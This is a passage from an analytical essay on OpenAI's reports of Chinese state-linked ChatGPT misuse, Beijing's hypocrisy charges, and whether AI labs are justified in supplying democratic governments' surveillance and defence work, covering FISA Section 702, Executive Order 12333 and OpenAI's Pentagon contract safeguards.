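Other sources lend some support to OpenAI's account. In 2023 Meta attributed Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence network, to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user's prompts led OpenAI to a website it had already tied to that network. Also in 2023, the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of harassing dissidents abroad through fake accounts and of hacking into their livestreams. Outsiders can look up all of this, along with the public posts, but they can't read the prompts, so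 they have to trust OpenAI about what the user wrote and when.

Mao was wrong to say that the accusation had no basis, because OpenAI had good evidence that someone ran the campaign against Takaichi and that the user had inside knowledge of it. OpenAI's evidence for a nationwide effort with hundreds of staff is much weaker, so the ministry would have had better grounds for contesting that claim.

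Liu's denial in October 2025 concerned more modest findings. OpenAI said that it could not verify any official use of the proposed tools, and that the activity looked like "individual users using ChatGPT, rather than large-scale, institutional adoption". One of those users only wanted a daily digest of news relevant to China, including coverage of the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. The findings support the claim that a few people, apparently working for state bodies, asked for help with surveillance proposals and research on critics, but they do not show that the Chinese government had adopted ChatGPT for surveillance.

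OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo went further, telling CNN that there was "a push within the People's Republic of China" to use AI for large-scale surveillance. He may well be right, but a handful of published accounts can't establish it, and Liu would have given a better answer if he had pointed that out.

### The argument about double standards

Chinese officials do accuse Western governments of hypocrisy, but the clearest examples come from other disputes. On 5 June 2026 a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about a Five Eyes warning that Chinese spies were posing as job recruiters. The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*, Mao called the warning "ironic" from a network that "has long engaged in espionage activities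 all over the world", a criticism of the five governments rather than of AI companies.

China's commerce ministry addressed the AI industry more directly on 27 July 2026, after US officials threatened sanctions over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, the ministry accused Washington of "double standards" and "AI hegemonism", and said that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It also said that the United States "turns a blind eye" to the fact that Chinese companies release their models very soon after the leading US ones, and that some Chinese models are ahead in certain capabilities. The ministry seems to be arguing that companies so close to the frontier had no need to copy. Its complaint was about trade, and it did not mention surveillance or OpenAI's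 bans.

Mao could have made the connection on February 27, when Bloomberg asked her about a Pentagon plan to spend another $12.6 billion on watching Chinese military movements. She replied that the United States uses the "China threat" as a pretext for a military build-up in Asia. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on surveillance and weapons came to a head that same week. CNN's report on the Takaichi case, Lyngaas' *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, covered the dispute too. But the ministry's transcript has no remark from Mao about US AI companies and surveillance.

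The direct accusation against OpenAI comes from people outside government. *OpenAI Threat Report*, a blog post sympathetic to China, points to PRISM, the NSA program that collected data from US internet companies, and to the CIA's interference in foreign elections. It complains that Americans call such activities "safeguarding national security" but call them a "threat" when China does the same. The post also objects that OpenAI refuses to serve people in China, accuses them of abusing the service, and cites that abuse as grounds for keeping them out. In the United States, a newsletter posted by NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, objects that OpenAI is presenting itself as a supplier of "intelligence" on states considered enemies.

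Beijing may avoid this argument because "you do it too" comes close to a confession. But the commerce ministry has made a similar argument about distillation. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, a note from a Georgetown University research center, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

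Even if the charge of hypocrisy were fair, it would not refute OpenAI's findings. Nothing the NSA does affects whether the user asked ChatGPT for a plan against Takaichi. But OpenAI could not then claim that it applies its rules to everyone.

OpenAI is vulnerable to that second criticism. In October 2025, CNN asked whether it knew of US military or intelligence agencies using ChatGPT for hacking. OpenAI did not answer directly and referred CNN to its policy of using AI in support of democracy. Former officials of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber unit, told CNN that the command was still exploring how to use AI in offensive operations. This doesn't show that the command used ChatGPT. But OpenAI reports on Chinese hackers who use its product and won't say whether American ones do, which gives outsiders little reason to consider its enforcement impartial.

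OpenAI doesn't present itself as neutral between governments. It announced the February report in a newsletter titled *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*. The word "hypocrisy" fits less well when OpenAI says openly whose side it is on. But its partiality also gives readers a reason to want outside confirmation of evidence only OpenAI can see, such as the prompts in the Takaichi case.

The people these operations target may care less about OpenAI's impartiality than about whether its findings are true. The World Uyghur Congress, an exile organization, discussed the October 2025 findings in its weekly brief, according to ANI's *China's tech tyranny unveiled* (2025). An online *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence* welcomed the February report as confirmation of what Teacher Li and other dissidents abroad "have experienced for years". It is unclear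 whether Li or his team wrote the statement. It also presents the figure of 300 operators in one province as fact, though OpenAI's only source for the figure was the user.

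## Is it justified to treat democratic governments differently?

OpenAI openly favors democratic governments, so the charge of selective enforcement depends on whether democracy is a relevant difference between one government's surveillance and another's. OpenAI and Anthropic both think it is. OpenAI makes the case most fully in its Principles of July 2026. Dario Amodei gave a shorter version that February, in his statement refusing the Defense Department's terms. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

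1. Advanced AI adds to the power of any state that has it.
2. Democratic governments answer to voters, courts and legislatures, which can stop them from abusing that power. Autocratic governments do not.
3. If democracies went without advanced AI while autocracies obtained it, the balance of power would shift against democracy and human rights.
4. Labs should therefore supply democratic governments, within limits, and refuse autocratic ones.

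OpenAI writes that powerful AI in the hands of any government, including a democratic one, could concentrate power, which is why it attaches limits. But it thinks decisions about force and intrusions on privacy belong to a government, not a company, if that government is accountable to its public and respects the rule of law. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. He also wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

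The balance-of-power argument gives labs a reason to help democracies defend themselves and spy on hostile states, but it doesn't give a US agency a reason to watch people in the United States. It also concerns what would happen if democracies had no advanced AI at all, which one lab's refusal would not cause. When Anthropic turned down the Defense Department's terms, OpenAI reached its own agreement the next day. The argument therefore gives labs as a group a reason to supply democracies, but it doesn't oblige any one lab to accept whatever a democratic government asks for.

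### Does accountability protect people abroad?

People outside the United States cannot vote there, and its constitution does little to protect them from its intelligence agencies. Kristina Irion, an information law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (2026) that this makes the rest of the world a legitimate target for AI-enabled mass surveillance. Irion points to two legal authorities.

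Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies make US communications companies hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. A special court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time but does not approve each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, based on official figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

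The other is Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. It gives military and intelligence agencies broad authority to conduct surveillance abroad without a court's approval or probable cause, according to *Executive Order 12333*, an explainer from the Washington watchdog group POGO. In The Steady State's *Executive Order 12333*, former national security officials defend the order as a set of binding limits, with detailed rules for information about US persons. They say its central principle is to collect intelligence on foreign powers and threats, "not to monitor Americans". Their defense supports Irion's point, because the limits they praise mainly protect Americans.

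The fight over renewing Section 702 shows that democratic accountability protects a country's own citizens more than foreigners. Congress let the law lapse on 12 June 2026. Agencies collect Americans' messages whenever those Americans are in contact with a foreign target, and reformers wanted them to get a warrant before searching for those messages. Political pressure seems to have had some effect, as the FBI reported 119,383 of these searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. But the warrant requirement that civil society groups are asking for would cover only Americans, so agencies could still search a German's or a Kenyan's messages without a warrant.

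The lapse has not stopped the collection, because existing court orders allow it to continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). If Congress has not renewed the law by then, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target. Foreigners who use US services would then gain some protection, though only as a side effect of a dispute about Americans. Two senior Republican senators have already urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

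Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* directs the same objection at the companies. The campaign group argues that a consumer company would look ridiculous if its privacy policy did not protect foreign customers, so AI companies should not accept that distinction in government contracts either. It also cites the UN human rights chief, who said that indiscriminate mass surveillance breaches international human rights law because nobody can assess whether it is necessary and proportionate for each person. That criticism applies most directly to bulk collection under the executive order, since Section 702 at least requires agencies to select targets.

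OpenAI answers in the Principles that mass domestic surveillance can do a particular kind of damage by undermining the relationship between a government and its people, on which democratic accountability depends. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinions, develops the point in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He writes that authoritarian governments have always needed a large, obedient bureaucracy to spy on their citizens, and that AI could replace it with agents that never leak or disobey. He imagines a tax agency staffed by AI whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each AI agent would see only its own case and might never learn why that person was chosen.

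Barak gives a good reason to consider domestic surveillance worse than foreign surveillance, since a government can arrest, tax and prosecute its own people, and can use what it learns to escape their control. He does not show that mass surveillance of foreigners is acceptable, and he says he worries that OpenAI has not ruled it out. Accountability to American voters is no reason to trust the US government with foreigners' private messages. The balance of power might still justify spying on a rival country's army or leaders, but not monitoring its whole population.

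The distinction between domestic and foreign surveillance also fits only some of OpenAI's Chinese cases. The Uyghur proposal concerned domestic surveillance, which Barak considers worse. But the promoters of the "Peer Review" tool claimed to be helping Chinese agents watch protests in Western countries. OpenAI still had good reason to ban them, because such a tool helps a government track people who protest against it. The same reason would apply to a US agency that tracked foreign critics of the United States.

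### How much surveillance is lawful?

OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" within certain limits, but US law permits much that ordinary people would call mass surveillance. In *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said that the government can legally buy Americans' data from commercial brokers. He added that buying enough of it and analyzing it with AI may amount to mass surveillance. Amodei had made the same point when he refused the department's terms.

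*Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) illustrates the scale with US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If just 1% of those users were American, the military obtained sensitive information about nearly a million Americans without setting out to track any of them.

Jain was speaking before the amendment of 2 March, which addresses part of his criticism by banning "deliberate" tracking with purchased data. But the digital rights group EFF counts "deliberate" among the contract's "weasel words". It points out that the government has insisted for years that it collects Americans' messages only incidentally, as a side effect of surveillance aimed abroad. An agency that bought the prayer app's data could argue that it had not deliberately tracked Americans, even if it knew their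 records would be included.

The meaning of "surveillance" is also unclear. According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that the word covers only the collection of data, not later searches of data it already holds. On that reading, an analyst who used OpenAI's system to search stored location records for people who had visited a particular place would not be conducting surveillance. The amendment mentions the "use" of purchased data, which suggests a broader meaning. But it applies only to "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", and OpenAI has not published definitions of those words.

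Laperruque thinks excluding the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies is a meaningful restriction, because they have the widest surveillance powers. But he asks whether an intelligence agency could have another part of the department run a task for it, or could use the system through a joint task force.

Jain also warned that the government could change its policies later. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the surveillance laws "as they exist today", so the department must meet today's standards even if the law becomes weaker. The published clauses do not clearly support this. They give a specific date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but they cite the surveillance laws only by name and refer to "applicable" directives on intelligence. A court might read that to mean whatever rules apply at the time. The full contract may settle this, but OpenAI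 has released only excerpts.

Besides the contract, OpenAI relies on its cleared staff and on classifiers (software that detects forbidden uses). Barak argues that these safeguards need not be perfect, because mass surveillance is inherently large-scale. An agency would presumably have to make so many requests that even an unreliable classifier would flag some of them.

Amodei was less hopeful. In a passage that Privacy International quotes, he wrote that a model has no information about where the data it analyzes came from, whether it concerns Americans or foreigners, or whether the people in it consented. This weakens Barak's point, because the contract's protection depends on whose records are being processed. A classifier may detect that someone is processing a million browsing records, but it cannot always identify whose they are.

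If staff did discover a violation, OpenAI says it could end the contract. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, has questioned this, noting that a government contractor usually can't end a contract just because the government breaks its terms, although OpenAI may have negotiated a broader right to do so.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. They can read the published clauses, but not the rest of the contract, the usage logs or the classifiers' results. OpenAI describes the exclusion of intelligence agencies without quoting the clause that creates it. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026), OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits to help government oversight bodies use AI tools. It also plans to test tools that would let reviewers examine the records behind decisions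 made with AI. These measures could help inspectors, but only authorized officials would see the findings.

In the same post, OpenAI concedes that "manual oversight of AI use in government cannot scale". This is awkward for its argument that people should trust democratic governments because public institutions oversee them. Those institutions have also done little to restrict government purchases of data. Congress has not banned such purchases, and Laperruque notes that no independent court has ruled on whether they are legal. Democracy is therefore only a partial safeguard, and a lab that relies on it should be able to say which court or oversight body would check a particular use, and how. OpenAI accepts something close to this in the Principles, where it says it should not deploy powerful systems if no appropriate body can meaningfully oversee them.

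### Is the United States still different enough?

The journalist Sigal Samuel has reported for years on China's use of AI against Uyghurs. In Vox's *The one question everyone should be asking after OpenAI's deal* (2026), she asks what the point would be of the United States winning the AI race if its government then built its own surveillance state. Defense Secretary Hegseth's threats against Anthropic reminded her of military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy that requires private technology companies to share their innovations with the military. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, told her that the threats copied the worst aspects of that policy.

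Samuel's evidence shows that the Defense Department put pressure on a company and fought hard to keep its options open, not that it has used AI for mass surveillance of Americans. She also grants that the United States and China differ. Anthropic could object in public and announce that it would sue, which she says would be unthinkable for a Chinese firm. Anthropic has since sued, with mixed results.

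Congress has resisted too. Lawmakers seemed to be moving toward a compromise on Section 702 until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence (DNI). Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte was the pick, and the Republican leader in the Senate said the country did not need "a weaponized DNI", according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Within days, Trump named someone else as permanent director.

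These checks were slow and incomplete. Anthropic lost its Defense Department contracts long before any court ruled in its favor. Pulte still took the job briefly, and Section 702 collection never stopped. Sledge reported that by November the top Democrats on the two intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before the new Congress met. Even so, a company and a legislature openly defied the executive over surveillance, and the executive did not get everything it wanted. That is a real difference from China that is relevant to how far a lab should trust each government.

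Samuel's objection still matters because that difference can shrink. If labs trust the US government because courts and elections restrain it, they should trust it less when those restraints weaken. OpenAI says "sustained or systemic misalignment" could lead it to limit or end a partnership, but it doesn't say what would count. It also says it has a "practical and civic reason" to work with US institutions because the United States is its home jurisdiction. That reason would remain even if the United States became much less democratic.

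### What about allies that are not democracies?

OpenAI allows "strategic alignment" to count in favor of US allies that do not fit a democratic framework. This conflicts with the claim that OpenAI trusts governments because they are accountable, since being allied with the US doesn't make an autocracy's courts and legislature more independent.

OpenAI replies that alignment should not decide the question by itself. Its named partners so far fit the democratic argument, since none is an autocracy. In July 2026, OpenAI listed cyber defense partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and institutions of the European Union, as well as work with the British government.

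But a factor that cannot decide a case alone can still decide between two otherwise equal cases. Suppose two autocracies with equally bad human rights records ask for the same surveillance tool, and only one is a US ally. If only the ally gets the tool, the alliance was the deciding factor. An alliance might be relevant to a request for missile defense, which would affect the balance of power between states. It is irrelevant to a request for a surveillance tool, because the people being watched are no safer when their government is friendly with Washington. Approving only the ally's request would therefore be selective enforcement.

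OpenAI says its decisions will build a body of "case law", which could show how much weight it gives to alignment. However, it promises only to share these precedents within the company. Outsiders will learn of any resulting changes to the Principles, but not necessarily of the decisions behind them.

### What would the same rule for every government require?

If the labs applied their own reasoning to every government, they would decide whether to allow surveillance by asking whether an independent court or similar body could stop the government from abusing the people it monitors, and whether anyone outside the agency could inspect what it did. Chinese police would fail this test at home, because the Communist Party controls the courts. A US agency could pass when monitoring named suspects inside the United States under court orders, but would fail when collecting foreigners' messages in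 bulk under Executive Order 12333. Surveillance under Section 702 falls somewhere in between, because a court reviews the procedures but not the individual targets.

By the critics' reasoning, no government should conduct mass surveillance of anyone. Irion wants binding international rules and wants the European Union to insist that the United States protect Europeans' data as well as it protects Americans'. Privacy International expects companies to respect everyone's privacy in every government contract. The critics' position leaves open what labs should do about narrower spying. If a lab helps the United States identify a Chinese spy, equal treatment might seem to require it to help China identify an American one. The critics could avoid that conclusion by requiring an independent body to review each target, which is close to what follows from the labs' own reasoning.

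Either rule would forbid a system that warns police or spies when members of an ethnic group travel, whichever government asked for it and wherever the group lived. OpenAI's published rules clearly forbid such a system only for domestic use. To apply its reasoning consistently, OpenAI would have to extend its ban on mass surveillance to people abroad, while still allowing foreign intelligence on specific targets under independent review.
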